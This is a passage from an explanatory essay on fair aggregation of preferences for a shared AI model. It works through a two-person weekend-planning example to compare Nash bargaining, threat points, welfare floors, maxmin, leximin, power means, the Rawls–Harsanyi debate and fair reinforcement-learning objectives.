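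Economists call this procedure *random dictatorship*. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, because a person's answer matters only when that person decides. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single model can match the lottery's expected utilities, or come as close as developers like, by varying its responses in the right proportions. Developers therefore wouldn't need to hold a lottery or train a model for each person.

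Ordinary RLHF may already be close to random dictatorship, which answers each request by picking an annotator at random and following that person's choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. Under this assumption, training on everyone's pooled comparisons has the same average effect on each person as random dictatorship. A designer who measures gains relative to random dictatorship is therefore roughly measuring them relative to standard training.

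The toss has weaknesses as a baseline. It ignores how much people care, so a few people with a lot at stake can start bargaining from a very low point if a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. Bargaining from the toss also loses the toss's protection against lying. If Ben claimed that plan C was worth only 2.5 to him, Nash's rule would select C every weekend, and he would really get 3 instead of 2.875.

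### What people could do without an agreement

Disagreement could instead mean that people stop sharing the assistant, so that each person's fallback is what they could get alone. Critch argues that if people can't agree on what a shared machine should do, they may get separate machines instead of a shared one. Suppose Ana can secure 5 by paying for her own assistant, while Ben can't afford one and would get nothing. Then d = (5, 0) and Nash's rule gives (7.5, 1.875), with plan A on three weekends in eight. Ben loses more than a third of what he had under plan C because Ana has more money.

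A person's payoff without an agreement can also depend on what others do. Suppose Ana owns a car that Ben borrows. If they planned their weekends separately and kept sharing the car, Ana would average 4 and Ben 2. Their separate plans form a *Nash equilibrium* if neither could do better by changing only their own behaviour. A Nash equilibrium is different from the Nash bargaining solution, and it often leaves both people worse off than they could be. With d = (4, 2) as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is plan C.

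Binois and colleagues point out that working out such an equilibrium requires dividing up control before the bargaining starts. The division is sometimes natural, as in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (Foglia, Pisani and Colao, 2026), which trained a network made of three smaller ones, each covering one region of a physics problem. In the first phase, each small network reduced the error in its own region until none could improve much by changing alone. The errors at that point became the disagreement point, and the second phase trained the whole network to increase the product of the improvements. The method did better than several established ones. But the bargainers in this case are error measures, and control over a household's money, time and belongings is much harder to divide.

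### The threat point

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which people can threaten each other. The disagreement point is then something people choose, in four steps:

1. Ana and Ben each choose what they will do if they can't agree, and commit to it.
2. These two actions determine the disagreement point.
3. Nash's rule selects an agreement from there.
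4. Both foresee this, so in the first step each chooses the action that leads to the best agreement for them, given what the other has chosen.

The *threat point* is a disagreement point from which neither person could get a better agreement by changing what they would do without one. Suppose Ana could leave the car at her office every weekend. Without an agreement, her own weekends would then be worth 3 instead of 4, and Ben's would be worth 0 instead of 2. She would never do this for its own sake, but if she commits to it, d becomes (3, 0) and Nash's rule gives (6.5, 2.625) instead of (6, 3). She loses nothing by making the threat as long as they reach an agreement.

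The threat works because Nash's rule compares how much each person gains over their fallback. When Ben's fallback drops to zero, any agreement seems to help him more, so the rule gives Ana more of what she wants. A threat can therefore help the person who makes it if carrying it out would hurt the other person enough, compared with how much it would hurt the one making the threat.

Ben would then have a reason to look for a threat of his own. If he could lower the value of separate weekends to Ana by 2 without lowering their value to himself, the two threats together would make d = (1, 0), and Nash's rule would select plan C again. Neither would have gained from the threats, but a real breakdown would now be much worse for both.

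| Basis for disagreement | d | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| No help | (0, 0) | (6, 3) |
| Ana used to choose on 3 weekends in 4 | (7.5, 1) | (8.08, 1.44) |
| Reference policy that picks evenly | (5.33, 2.33) | (6.11, 2.92) |
| Coin toss over who decides | (5, 2) | (6.17, 2.875) |
| Ana can secure 5 alone | (5, 0) | (7.5, 1.875) |
| Separate weekends, sharing the car | (4, 2) | (6, 3) |
| Only Ana threatens | (3, 0) | (6.5, 2.625) |

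Bargaining under a threat can even leave the threatened person worse off than if everyone had just acted in their own interest. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example in which two players get 3 each if both act in their own interest. One of them could instead reduce the other to −3 by giving up one unit. They get 4 each if they bargain from (3, 3), but if they bargain from the threat point, the threatened player gets 2.5 and the other gets 4.75.

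Treutlein has two objections to using the threat point. It assumes that people can credibly commit to doing things they won't want to do when the time comes, which humans often can't. It also leads to agreements based on coercion, and Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to reward coercion.

### Can bargaining depend less on threats?

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a writer who uses the name Diffractor looks for a replacement. Diffractor begins with a related rule for people who can pay each other, which also lets each side choose a threatening fallback and then splits the gains equally. If Ana finds a free way to do Ben $1,000 worth of harm, this rule lets her demand $500 for not using it. People therefore have a reason to invent ways of hurting each other, even if they never use them.

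Diffractor proposes counting a fallback only if each person would want to carry it out, given what the other is doing. The disagreement point then has to be an equilibrium. Diffractor prefers *correlated equilibria*, in which people can coordinate their actions through a shared random signal, because they are easier to compute.

This rule defeats Ana's threat. Leaving the car at the office would make her own weekends worse, so d stays at (4, 2) and the assistant plans C. But suppose she could make her separate weekends very slightly better than 4 by renting the car out. Renting it out would then be her best choice, Ben's fallback would drop to 0, and Nash's rule would give about (7, 2.25), which is even more for Ana than she got from the original threat. The proposal removes the reward for pure spite but can still reward harm that slightly benefits the person who causes it.

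Diffractor also acknowledges that there are usually many equilibria, with no obvious way to choose among them, and that it isn't clear how to extend the idea to more than two people. A commenter on the post added that people might have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining, to move the equilibrium in their favour. Another suggestion was to use what actually happens when talks fail as the disagreement point, but this is hard to observe if people normally reach an agreement.

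Treutlein shows how an equilibrium can fail as a baseline for three people. If each acts separately, they get 5, 5 and 15. The first two could cooperate and get 8 each, but the third would then get only 5. No outcome gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15. If the third insists on 15, the other two do better by making their own deal.

Treutlein's alternative baseline is the best each person could do if the others chose the response worst for that person from those that are Pareto-optimal for some group they belong to. This excludes spite but allows that the others might cooperate. In the example it lowers the third person's baseline to 5, so bargaining starts from (5, 5, 5). But it doesn't solve the problem of the rented car, because renting it out is best for Ana.

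Unlike a negotiator, the designer of an assistant can leave the threat out of the calculation. Ana could still leave her car at the office, but she would give up plan C, worth 6 to her, for weekends worth 3.

### Unjust starting points

A starting point can be unfair even if nobody makes a threat. The philosopher John Rawls made the best-known version of this objection in *A Theory of Justice*. He was responding to Braithwaite's *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, which used bargaining theory to divide evenings between a pianist and a trumpeter who disturbed each other by playing at the same time. The trumpeter got more evenings because he preferred both playing at once to neither playing, and the pianist did not. Rawls objected that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

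Rawls later made the point more broadly, in a passage quoted in Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025). He held that fair terms for a society must not reflect people's power, wealth or natural abilities, or the bargaining advantages that build up over the society's history. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, but the objection also applies to any baseline for planning a weekend that reflects what Ana can afford or who used to get their way. In these cases Ben gets less than he would under plan C, without having done anything to deserve it.

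Philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes disagree. They see morality as a set of rules that benefit everyone who follows them. The rules therefore have to take account of what each person could get without them, because someone who can do well alone has no reason to accept less.

A designer can answer Rawls's objection by choosing a baseline that is fair in itself. For instance, the assistant could use the coin toss, which gives Ana and Ben equal chances to decide, instead of the fallback they would have in real life.

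But the choice of baseline then largely determines the outcome. A designer who wanted Ana to have plan A on half of all weekends could choose d = (6, 0), and Nash's rule would give (8, 1.5). Every Pareto-optimal outcome is the Nash solution for some disagreement point, since the designer could use the outcome itself as d. Calling the result a fair bargain therefore adds little without a separate argument for the choice of d.

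With an invented baseline, the solution also no longer predicts what Ana and Ben would get by haggling, so models of real negotiation no longer support it. The axioms still apply, and they are a reason to use Nash's rule once there is a fair baseline, but they can't show that the baseline is fair.

The Hobbesian argument is right that a fair baseline might drive away someone with a good alternative. But the assistant can take alternatives into account without using them as the disagreement point. If Ana can get 5 alone, she has no reason to leave, because plan C already gives her 6. If she could get 7 alone, the designer could keep d = (0, 0) and add a requirement that she get at least 7. The result would be (7, 2.25). Using (7, 0) as the disagreement point would instead give (8.5, 1.125), so Ana would get much more than she needs to stay and Ben would get half of what he gets under the requirement.

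### Welfare floors

A *welfare floor* is a minimum utility that a person must get. Wojtowicz and colleagues use floors to limit the harm that a utilitarian objective can do. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of utilities, but only among policies that keep everyone at or above their floor. They suggest several possible floors, including the utility people would get from a model that chooses at random, the utility they would get from a procedure in which nobody gains by lying (such as random dictatorship), and the maxmin value, which is the highest level that everybody can reach at once.

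The table shows what these floors do if the assistant otherwise maximises the ordinary sum.

| Floor | Minimum for Ana | Minimum for Ben | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | (10, 0) |
| Coin toss over who decides | 5 | 2 | (7.33, 2) |
| Random choice among the three plans | 5.33 | 2.33 | (6.89, 2.33) |
| Maxmin value | 3.43 | 3.43 | (3.43, 3.43) |

In every row with a floor, Ben gets exactly his minimum, which is the main difference from bargaining. If the coin toss is the floor, Ben gets 2 and Ana takes all the gains, whereas Nash's rule with the coin toss as the disagreement point shares the gains and gives Ben 2.875. A floor is therefore suitable for preventing serious harm, but not for dividing benefits.

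Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Under the first two floors in the table, each unit of Ben's utility counts as much as 4/3 units of Ana's, the weight at which plans A and C tie. Under the maxmin floor, it counts as much as 6 units. The designer can choose a floor and let it determine the weights, which is probably easier than choosing weights and hoping they protect everyone.

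Designers can set the random-choice and coin-toss floors without comparing Ana's utility with Ben's, but the maxmin floor requires such a comparison.

To measure how much floors lower average welfare, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses, then calculated how each person would fare under different objectives. The utilitarian sum, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than random responses would have. A floor kept everyone at or above the chosen level but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this loss came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet. These results come from calculations with preferences reduced to 15 features, so a model trained to meet the same floors might do better or worse.

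### When people disagree about the future

The comparisons above assume that Ana and Ben agree about what each policy will lead to. Fixed weights can fail when people disagree about this, as in the earlier example where Alice and Bob expected the cake to be different colours. Critch, and later Critch and Russell, worked out what has to replace fixed weights.

In this theory, called *negotiable reinforcement learning*, two people with different beliefs agree in advance on a policy for a machine that will act for both of them. A policy is Pareto-optimal by their own estimates if it meets two conditions. It has to use each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person, and it has to adjust their weights as the machine observes the world:

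current weight = starting weight × probability the person gave to what the machine has observed

Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that next weekend will be sunny, while Ben thinks there is an 80% chance of rain. How much each of them values a plan doesn't depend on the weather. Each unit of Ben's utility starts with twice the weight of Ana's, so without any observations the assistant would plan C. If the weekend is sunny, Ana's weight is multiplied by 0.8 and Ben's by 0.2, so his units count for half as much as hers and the assistant plans A. If it rains, his units count for eight times as much as hers and the assistant plans B.

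Before the weather is known, both of them prefer this policy to plan C. Ana expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 from it, compared with 6 from plan C, and Ben expects 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, compared with 3. In effect, they are betting on the weather, and the assistant gives the winner control of the weekend.

The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that serves only Ana is also Pareto-optimal. Critch notes that the theory has to be extended to account for what each person could get without an agreement, so it still needs a disagreement point.

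There is also reason to doubt that this kind of agreement is good for people. Ana and Ben both expect to gain, but they can't both be right about the weather. If the true chance of sun is 50%, the policy gives them 5 and 2 on average, and plan C would have been better for both. The effect can build up over time. If they make the same bet every weekend and the first two are sunny, the assistant ends up giving Ben's interests so little weight that it chooses plan A on the third weekend even if it rains.

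Critch's theorem assumes that both people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In a household, much of the disagreement may arise because one person hasn't seen the forecast, and an assistant can show it to both before they agree to anything.

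## How do Nash social welfare and maxmin differ?

A bargaining rule depends on what people would get without an agreement. A designer can avoid specifying this by scoring every outcome on how well off the group is as a whole and having the assistant aim for the highest score. The utilitarian sum, the product used by Nash social welfare and the minimum used by maxmin are all such scores, and they belong to a single family of averages.

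### From the sum to the minimum

The *power mean* of n positive utilities is

Mₚ = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how much priority the worse-off get. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum. As p falls, an extra unit counts for more if it goes to someone who has little.

The formula is undefined at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. When p is close to 0, uᵖ is roughly 1 + p × log u, so the average of these terms is roughly 1 + p × (the average logarithm). Raising that to the power 1/p gives roughly e to the power of the average logarithm, which is the geometric mean. That mean is the nth root of the product of the n utilities, so it ranks outcomes the same way Nash social welfare does.

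As p goes towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest utility. Plan C gives Ana 6 and Ben 3. With p = −10, Ben's term, 3⁻¹⁰, is 1,024 times as large as Ana's, 6⁻¹⁰, so hers barely affects the mean. The mean is then 3.2, close to Ben's utility of 3.

The table shows which mix of plans has the highest power mean for different values of p.

| p | Name | Ana | Ben | Weekend plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
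| 1 | Average | 10 | 0 | A always |
| 0.8 | – | 7.60 | 1.80 | A 40%, C 60% |
| 0 | Geometric mean (Nash) | 6 | 3 | C always |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 6 | 3 | C always |
| −3 | – | 4.97 | 3.17 | C 83%, B 17% |
| −10 | – | 3.94 | 3.34 | C 66%, B 34% |
| −∞ | Minimum (maxmin) | 3.43 | 3.43 | C 57%, B 43% |

Plan C is best for every p between about −1.6 and 0.6, so designers who disagree about how much priority the worse-off deserve could still agree on it.

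Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* derives this family from a few requirements. The score should go up when anyone's utility goes up, ignore people's names and not jump when utilities change slightly. If a choice makes no difference to somebody, that person's utility shouldn't affect it, which makes the score a sum with a separate term for each person. Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number shouldn't change the ranking, so each term has to be a power or a logarithm. Moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without changing the total or widening the gap, should never lower the score. That rules out values of p above 1. With p = 2, for example, (9, 0) would score higher than (6, 3), because 81 is more than 45.

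Nash social welfare and maxmin often agree when options have the same total utility. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) imagine a population in which half the people value three options at 1, ½ and 0 and the other half value them at 0, ½ and 1. All three options have the same total, but the middle one has both the highest product and the highest minimum, so it is best under both objectives.

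### Leximin

Plain maxmin can miss gains to other people because it depends only on the lowest utility. Suppose Ana and Ben have a housemate whose utility is 0.3 under every plan. The minimum is 0.3 both under plan C, which gives Ana and Ben (6, 3), and when the assistant alternates between A and B, which gives them (5, 2). Maxmin ranks the two equally, although Ana and Ben would both prefer C.

*Leximin* removes this problem. To compare two outcomes, it lists the utilities in each from lowest to highest. If the lowest utilities differ, the outcome with the higher one is better. If they are equal, leximin compares the second-lowest, and so on. Here the housemate gets 0.3 either way, but Ben gets 3 from C and only 2 from alternating, so C is better. The best mix under leximin gives Ana and Ben 3.43 each, the same as if the housemate weren't there.

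The ranking by power means approaches leximin as the exponent p falls towards minus infinity, but no formula can express leximin itself as a single number. Leximin is therefore awkward to use with an ordinary learning algorithm, which maximises a single number.

Leximin also gives up an attractive property of the egalitarian solution, that no one ends up with less when new options appear. In an example of Moulin's, Ann enjoys hitting a tennis ball against a wall, while Bob and Chris only enjoy playing with a partner. If they have one racquet, Ann gets it and plays all the time. If they have two, leximin has the three pairs take turns, so each person plays two thirds of the time and Ann is worse off. This happens because leximin avoids waste when there is one racquet, which gives Ann an advantage that she loses when there are two.

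### What each rule needs to know

The next table changes Ben's numbers in two ways that leave his choices between gambles the same. The results are in his original units.

| Rule | Original numbers | Ben's numbers × 10 | Ben's numbers + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (10, 0) | (0, 4) | (10, 0) |
| Nash social welfare | (6, 3) | (6, 3) | (8.33, 1.25) |
| Maxmin | (3.43, 3.43) | (8.82, 0.88) | (7.14, 2.14) |

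Multiplying by 10 has an effect similar to that of rating Ben's weekends out of 100 earlier. The sum switches to Ben's favourite plan, Nash social welfare stays at C, and maxmin moves towards Ana's favourite, with plan A on 71% of weekends and C on the rest.

Adding 5 to Ben's utilities doesn't change how the sum ranks the plans, since every plan's total rises by 5, but it does affect the other two rules. In Nash bargaining, Ben's disagreement point would also rise by 5 and cancel the change. Nash social welfare measures from a fixed zero instead, so Ben now seems to have a good weekend even under plan A.

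The sum therefore needs comparable units, which means the designer has to know how a gain for Ben compares in size with a gain for Ana, but not who is better off. Maxmin needs comparable levels. If the assistant can't mix plans, the designer only has to know who is better off than whom under each plan, not by how much. Nash social welfare needs a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit. Moulin notes that each rule is the only reasonable score with its particular kind of independence.

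A meaningful zero for utility can be hard to find. Moulin considers where to build a facility such as a swimming pool when each resident wants it close to home. Zero could be the utility of a pool at some fixed distance from a resident's home, or of a pool as far away as the town's layout allows. Both seem natural, but maximizing the Nash product can select different sites depending on which the planner uses. The site that minimizes total travel distance doesn't depend on this choice.

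These requirements also determine which lies help the person telling them. People gain by exaggerating how much they care under the sum, and by understating it under maxmin. For example, if Ben divided his numbers by 10, a maxmin assistant would plan B on 93% of weekends and he would really get 3.93. Neither lie works under Nash social welfare, but people can still gain by misstating their zero, much as Ben gained under Nash bargaining by claiming that he wouldn't accept less than 2.5.

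Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, defends interpersonal comparisons. To compare Ben's utility with her own, Ana would have to imagine having his circumstances, tastes, upbringing and biology. Harsanyi argues that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so such comparisons have true answers, even if people often get them wrong. People also make these comparisons all the time, for example when they decide which relative needs their help more. This is a good defence of rough comparisons, but it gives much less support to precise claims, such as that Ana's best weekend is worth exactly two and a half times as much as Ben's, and the sum can depend on such claims.

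### A guaranteed share

Nash social welfare protects each person without a common unit. If nobody's utility can fall below zero and the assistant can mix plans, each of n people gets at least 1/n of their ideal, the most they could get from any plan. Moulin proves this for two people with a diagram, but a short argument works for any number:

1. Let u be the outcome with the largest product and v any other feasible outcome. Suppose the assistant replaces a small fraction of u with v. Each person's utility changes in proportion to (vᵢ − uᵢ)/uᵢ.
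2. For small changes, the percentage change in a product is the sum of the percentage changes in its factors. No change can raise the largest product, so Σ (vᵢ − uᵢ)/uᵢ can't be positive. This means that Σ vᵢ/uᵢ is at most n.
3. Now let v be one person's favourite outcome. No term in the sum is negative, so that person's own term can't be more than n. Their ideal is therefore at most n times what they get under u.

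For Ana and Ben, plan A gives 10/6 + 0/3 = 1.67 in step 2, and plan B gives 0/6 + 4/3 = 1.33. Both are below 2, as required. Ana is guaranteed 5 and Ben 2, and maximizing Nash welfare gives them 6 and 3. Maximizing the sum gives Ben nothing, and maxmin gives Ana 3.43, about a third of her ideal.

The guarantee is small in a large group, but no rule can guarantee more in every case. If six people each want a different plan and get nothing from the other five plans, they can't all have more than a sixth of their ideal.

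Under Nash social welfare, people who want the same thing can in effect pool their shares. In another of Moulin's examples, colleagues share a radio and each likes exactly one of five stations. Maximizing the sum of utilities means playing the most popular station all day. Under maxmin, each station gets a fifth of the time, even if one has twenty fans and another has one. Under Nash social welfare, each station gets time in proportion to its number of fans.

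Nash social welfare also favors people who are easy to satisfy, whereas maxmin spends extra time on those who are harder to satisfy. Suppose there are five listeners and five stations. Two listeners like only one station each, and nobody else likes those stations. The other three each like two of the remaining three stations, and each of those stations has two fans. Maxmin gives all five listeners something they like 28.6% of the time. Nash social welfare plays each station 20% of the time, so the three flexible listeners hear something they like 40% of the time and the other two 20%.

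Maxmin does better in a different example. Two people each have 20 hours to divide between growing corn and leisure, and each person's utility is the smaller of their units of corn and their hours of leisure. At first each grows one unit of corn an hour and gets a utility of 10. Then one of them becomes twice as productive. Maxmin gives both people 12. Nash social welfare leaves the productive person at 10 and gives the other 15. Maximizing the sum gives the productive person only 6.7 and the other 20, because the pair loses less corn when the less productive person takes an hour of leisure. Maxmin is the only one of the three objectives that leaves the productive person better off than before.

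### Someone who is hard to please

The usual objection to maxmin is that one person who gets little from any plan can control the result. Suppose Cy joins Ana and Ben, and gets 0.5 from plan B, 0.4 from plan C and 0.3 from plan A.

Cy is now the worst-off person under plan C, so an assistant using maxmin tries to help him. It plans B on 92% of weekends and C on the others, which gives Ana and Cy 0.49 each and Ben 3.92. Compared with plan C, Ana falls from 6 to 0.49 so that Cy can gain 0.09.

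Nash social welfare still chooses plan C. In the test from step 2, plan A gives 2.42 and plan B gives 2.58, but with three people a plan needs more than 3 to beat C. Always choosing B would raise Cy's utility by a quarter and Ben's by a third, but reduce Ana's to zero. Other welfare functions in the same family are more sensitive to Cy. The harmonic mean, which also chose plan C for two people, would now choose plan B on 47% of weekends.

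One egalitarian reply is to compare gains instead of levels. Suppose Cy isn't there and Ben has a chronic illness that makes every weekend, planned or not, worth 4 less to him. Maxmin would plan B every weekend if applied to levels, but if applied to gains over an unplanned weekend, it would again give each person 3.43. Some egalitarians would reject this change because they think a sick person should get extra help. Comparing gains also doesn't solve the problem with Cy, whose gains are even smaller than his levels. If the assistant measured his gains from his worst plan, it would plan B on 97% of weekends.

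Comparing fractions of each person's ideal works better. Cy gets at least 60% of his ideal from any plan, so he is no longer the worst off, and the assistant returns to the Kalai–Smorodinsky mix of A on 13% of weekends and C on 87%. But this comparison treats Cy as better off than Ana because he expects so little, which is odd for a rule meant to help the badly off.

The designer could also set a floor for each person and give them priority only until they reach it. If each person's floor is what they would get from a random choice among the three plans, Cy's floor is 0.4. An assistant that maximises the sum subject to these floors chooses plan C every weekend. This seems the best reply, because it protects Cy without letting a tiny improvement for him outweigh everything else.

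Nash social welfare has a similar weakness near zero. If one person gets nothing, the product is zero, however well everyone else does. Suppose Cy got nothing from A or C and only 0.001 from B. The largest product would then come from planning B on two weekends in three and A on the third. Ana would get 3.33 and Ben 2.67, both less than under plan C, while Cy would gain less than 0.001. An even smaller benefit to Cy from B would lead to the same policy, since the rule ignores his units. If he got nothing from any plan, every policy would have a product of zero, and the rule couldn't choose between them unless the designer left him out.

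Cy's small numbers therefore matter little when they range from 0.3 to 0.5, but a great deal when they start at zero. We can't tell from his choices between gambles which range is correct. A designer who uses the Nash product needs other evidence of what counts as zero, and should be especially careful with people close to it.

### Rawls, Harsanyi and the worst-off

Rawls made the best-known case for giving priority to the worst-off. In *A Theory of Justice*, he asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own talents, wealth or position. He argued that they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position. This leads to the *difference principle*, which judges economic inequalities by how they affect the least advantaged. Harsanyi notes that Rawls preferred the leximin version where ties matter.

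Rawls applied this principle to *primary goods* rather than utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes these as general means that people need for almost any plan of life. They include rights, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect. Expensive tastes therefore don't give someone a claim to more income, so Cy's complaint wouldn't count.

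Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment before Rawls but reached a different conclusion. He assumed that people behind the veil would have an equal chance of being anyone and would maximise their expected utility, so they would choose the plan with the highest average utility. Someone with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben expects 5 from plan A and 4.5 from plan C, and so chooses A.

Harsanyi argues in a 1975 article that maxmin is an irrational way to make decisions. Suppose someone can take a dull, badly paid job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Under maxmin, they should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. He sees similar problems with the difference principle, which applies maxmin to moral questions. In one of his cases, a doctor has enough antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the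 other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer even if treated. Under the difference principle, the doctor should treat the patient with cancer, but Harsanyi thinks common sense favors treating the otherwise healthy one.

Rawls objected that people behind the veil have no evidence for any probabilities. Harsanyi replied that they can't avoid using probabilities. If someone has to choose between winning $100 if a candidate is elected and winning $100 if the candidate loses, their choice shows which result they treat as at least as likely as the other. In the same way, a person who follows maxmin acts as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off member of society, and Harsanyi saw no reason to believe that.

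Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguished maxmin as a standard for distributing goods from maxmin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and said that his reasons for the first did not depend on the second. He later based the difference principle on reciprocity. According to Otsuka, Rawls starts that argument from an equal division of income and wealth and asks whether everyone benefits from moving away from it. For Ana and Ben, a rough equivalent would be equal turns at choosing the weekend, which gives them (5, 2), and both benefit from moving to plan C.

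Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, not about a technical point in decision theory. Harsanyi's equal chances of being each person express an impersonal ideal in which only the combined utilities matter. Rawls's version, without probabilities, expresses autonomy and reciprocity between separate people. This seems right, because Harsanyi's argument about bets shows how a rational person should gamble with their own life, but not that a loss to Ben is acceptable because Ana gains more.

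Rawls replied to cases like the antibiotic by writing that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meant for a society's basic institutions and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi called this a poor defence, because the same problem arises when a country decides how to divide medical resources among hundreds of thousands of patients. He also asked how many people a decision would have to affect before the moral principles changed.

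Harsanyi is right that the number of people alone can't determine whether maxmin applies. But basic institutions also shape people's whole lives and are hard to leave, unlike an assistant that plans weekends. So a designer can't simply cite Rawls to support maxmin for a household.

What the assistant distributes may matter more than how many people it serves. Moulin thinks it is reasonable to put a swimming pool where total travel is lowest, even if that is far from a few isolated residents, but finds equal access more attractive for a police station or post office. Similarly, maxmin is easier to defend for an assistant that helps people get medical care than for one that chooses their entertainment.

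### The case for the product

In 1979 the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura showed that Nash social welfare, which ranks outcomes for a society by the product of people's gains, is the only ranking that satisfies their axioms. They assumed that there is an *origin*, an outcome that everyone ranks last or tied for last, and measured gains from it. The axioms require the ranking to respect unanimous preferences, treat people alike and not jump when preferences change slightly. The comparison of two outcomes must also depend only on how people rate those two and the origin.

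The result depends on the origin. If it is an unplanned weekend, worth 0 to each of them, Ana and Ben get plan C. But suppose the designer used a catastrophe worth −30 to both. Plan A would then have a product of 40 × 30 = 1,200, and plan C only 36 × 33 = 1,188. Ben's bad weekends are a minor loss compared with a catastrophe, so the rule selects plan A, as the sum does. The origin should therefore be the worst result of the decision at hand, not the worst thing that could happen to someone.

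More recently, *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) presents the product as a compromise between the sum and maxmin. Both the sum and maxmin need a common scale for people's utilities, and there is no obvious way to find one. If the designer has a zero for each person and knows how much weight each person deserves, there is always a scale on which the Nash outcome is optimal under both rules.

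For Ana and Ben, the scale is the one used in Nash's proof, where plan C is worth (1, 1) and no outcome has an average above 1. C therefore has the highest average. It also has the highest minimum, because no outcome can give both people more than 1. Step 2 of the guarantee shows the same for larger groups.

This is a useful way to understand the product but a weaker argument for it. The scale comes from the list of available plans, not from anything about Ana and Ben. With plans A, B and C, one of Ben's units counts as much as 2 of Ana's. If plan D, worth (10, 2.8), became available, one of Ben's units would count as much as 3.6 of Ana's, although neither person's tastes had changed. Someone who thinks utilities really are comparable has no reason to accept a scale that changes with the available plans.

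Garrabrant also accepts a consequence that many decision theorists reject. In one example, a couple is choosing where to live. The husband prefers Boston and the wife Atlanta, and they would choose Boston because his preference is stronger. Then he gets an 80% chance of a job in California, which would suit him much better than either city. Garrabrant thinks they could reasonably agree to go to Atlanta if the job falls through, because the husband's expected utility is already high. Under standard theory, their choice between Boston and Atlanta shouldn't depend on a job he didn't get. The husband could object afterwards for the same reason, since he would be giving up Boston in return for a benefit he never received.

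## How can an assistant be fair over a long series of decisions?

The rules described so far choose between lists of utilities, such as (6, 3) for plan C. An assistant that plans every weekend for years makes a series of decisions, and an early decision can limit later ones. The assistant can also make up for a disappointment this month by favoring that person next month. The methods below assume that the assistant knows or can observe each person's reward. Learning these rewards from people's feedback is a separate problem.

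### One reward for each person

The standard model for a series of decisions is a *Markov decision process*. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. Each action usually brings a single reward, but for a shared assistant it brings one reward per person, so every policy has a list of expected returns. The feasible set contains all the lists that some policy can achieve.

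Suppose plan A is an expensive trip that Ana and Ben can't take two weekends in a row. The process then has two states. In the *free* state, the assistant can choose any plan. A trip puts the process in the *saving* state for the next weekend, when only B and C are possible, and then it returns to the free state. Planning C every weekend still gives averages of (6, 3), but the assistant can no longer choose A every weekend. The highest total now comes from alternating between A and C, which gives averages of (8, 1.5).

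It is easier to search for the best policy if we describe each policy by its *state–action frequencies*. Let x(s, a) be the share of weekends on which the process is in state s and the assistant takes action a. Each person's average is then a weighted sum of these shares:

Ana = 10 × x(free, A) + 6 × [x(free, C) + x(saving, C)]

Ben = 4 × [x(free, B) + x(saving, B)] + 3 × [x(free, C) + x(saving, C)]

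The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1. They also have to fit the way the states follow each other. Here, there must be as many saving weekends as trips:

x(saving, B) + x(saving, C) = x(free, A)

Any shares that meet these conditions correspond to a policy that picks plans in each state in proportion to their shares. The average of two valid sets of shares is also valid, so the feasible set is convex here too.

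Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use these frequencies to turn fair objectives into standard optimisation problems. For maxmin, the problem is to

maximise t, subject to Ana ≥ t, Ben ≥ t and the conditions on the shares

This is a *linear programme*, because the objective and all the conditions are weighted sums. Maximising Nash social welfare means maximising log(Ana) + log(Ben) under the same conditions on the shares. This problem is *concave*, so a search can't get stuck on a lower peak. Computers can solve both kinds of problem efficiently. In the example, neither solution includes a trip. The maxmin solution is C on 57% of weekends and B on 43%, and the Nash social welfare solution is C every weekend, as before.

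The *generalised Gini* objective lies between the sum and maxmin. It sorts people's returns from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest. If the lower of two returns has weight w and the higher has 1 − w, then without the limit on trips the assistant plans A when w is below 4/7, plans C when w is between 4/7 and 6/7, and gives both people 3.43 when w is above 6/7. Umer Siddique, Paul Weng and Matthieu Zimmer trained neural networks on this objective in 2020. The objective also leads to a linear programme, but with a condition for every possible ordering of the people, or about 3.6 million for ten people. Mandal and Gan show that a solver can sort people by their current returns and check only the condition for that ordering.

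### Why fixed weights can miss the fair policy

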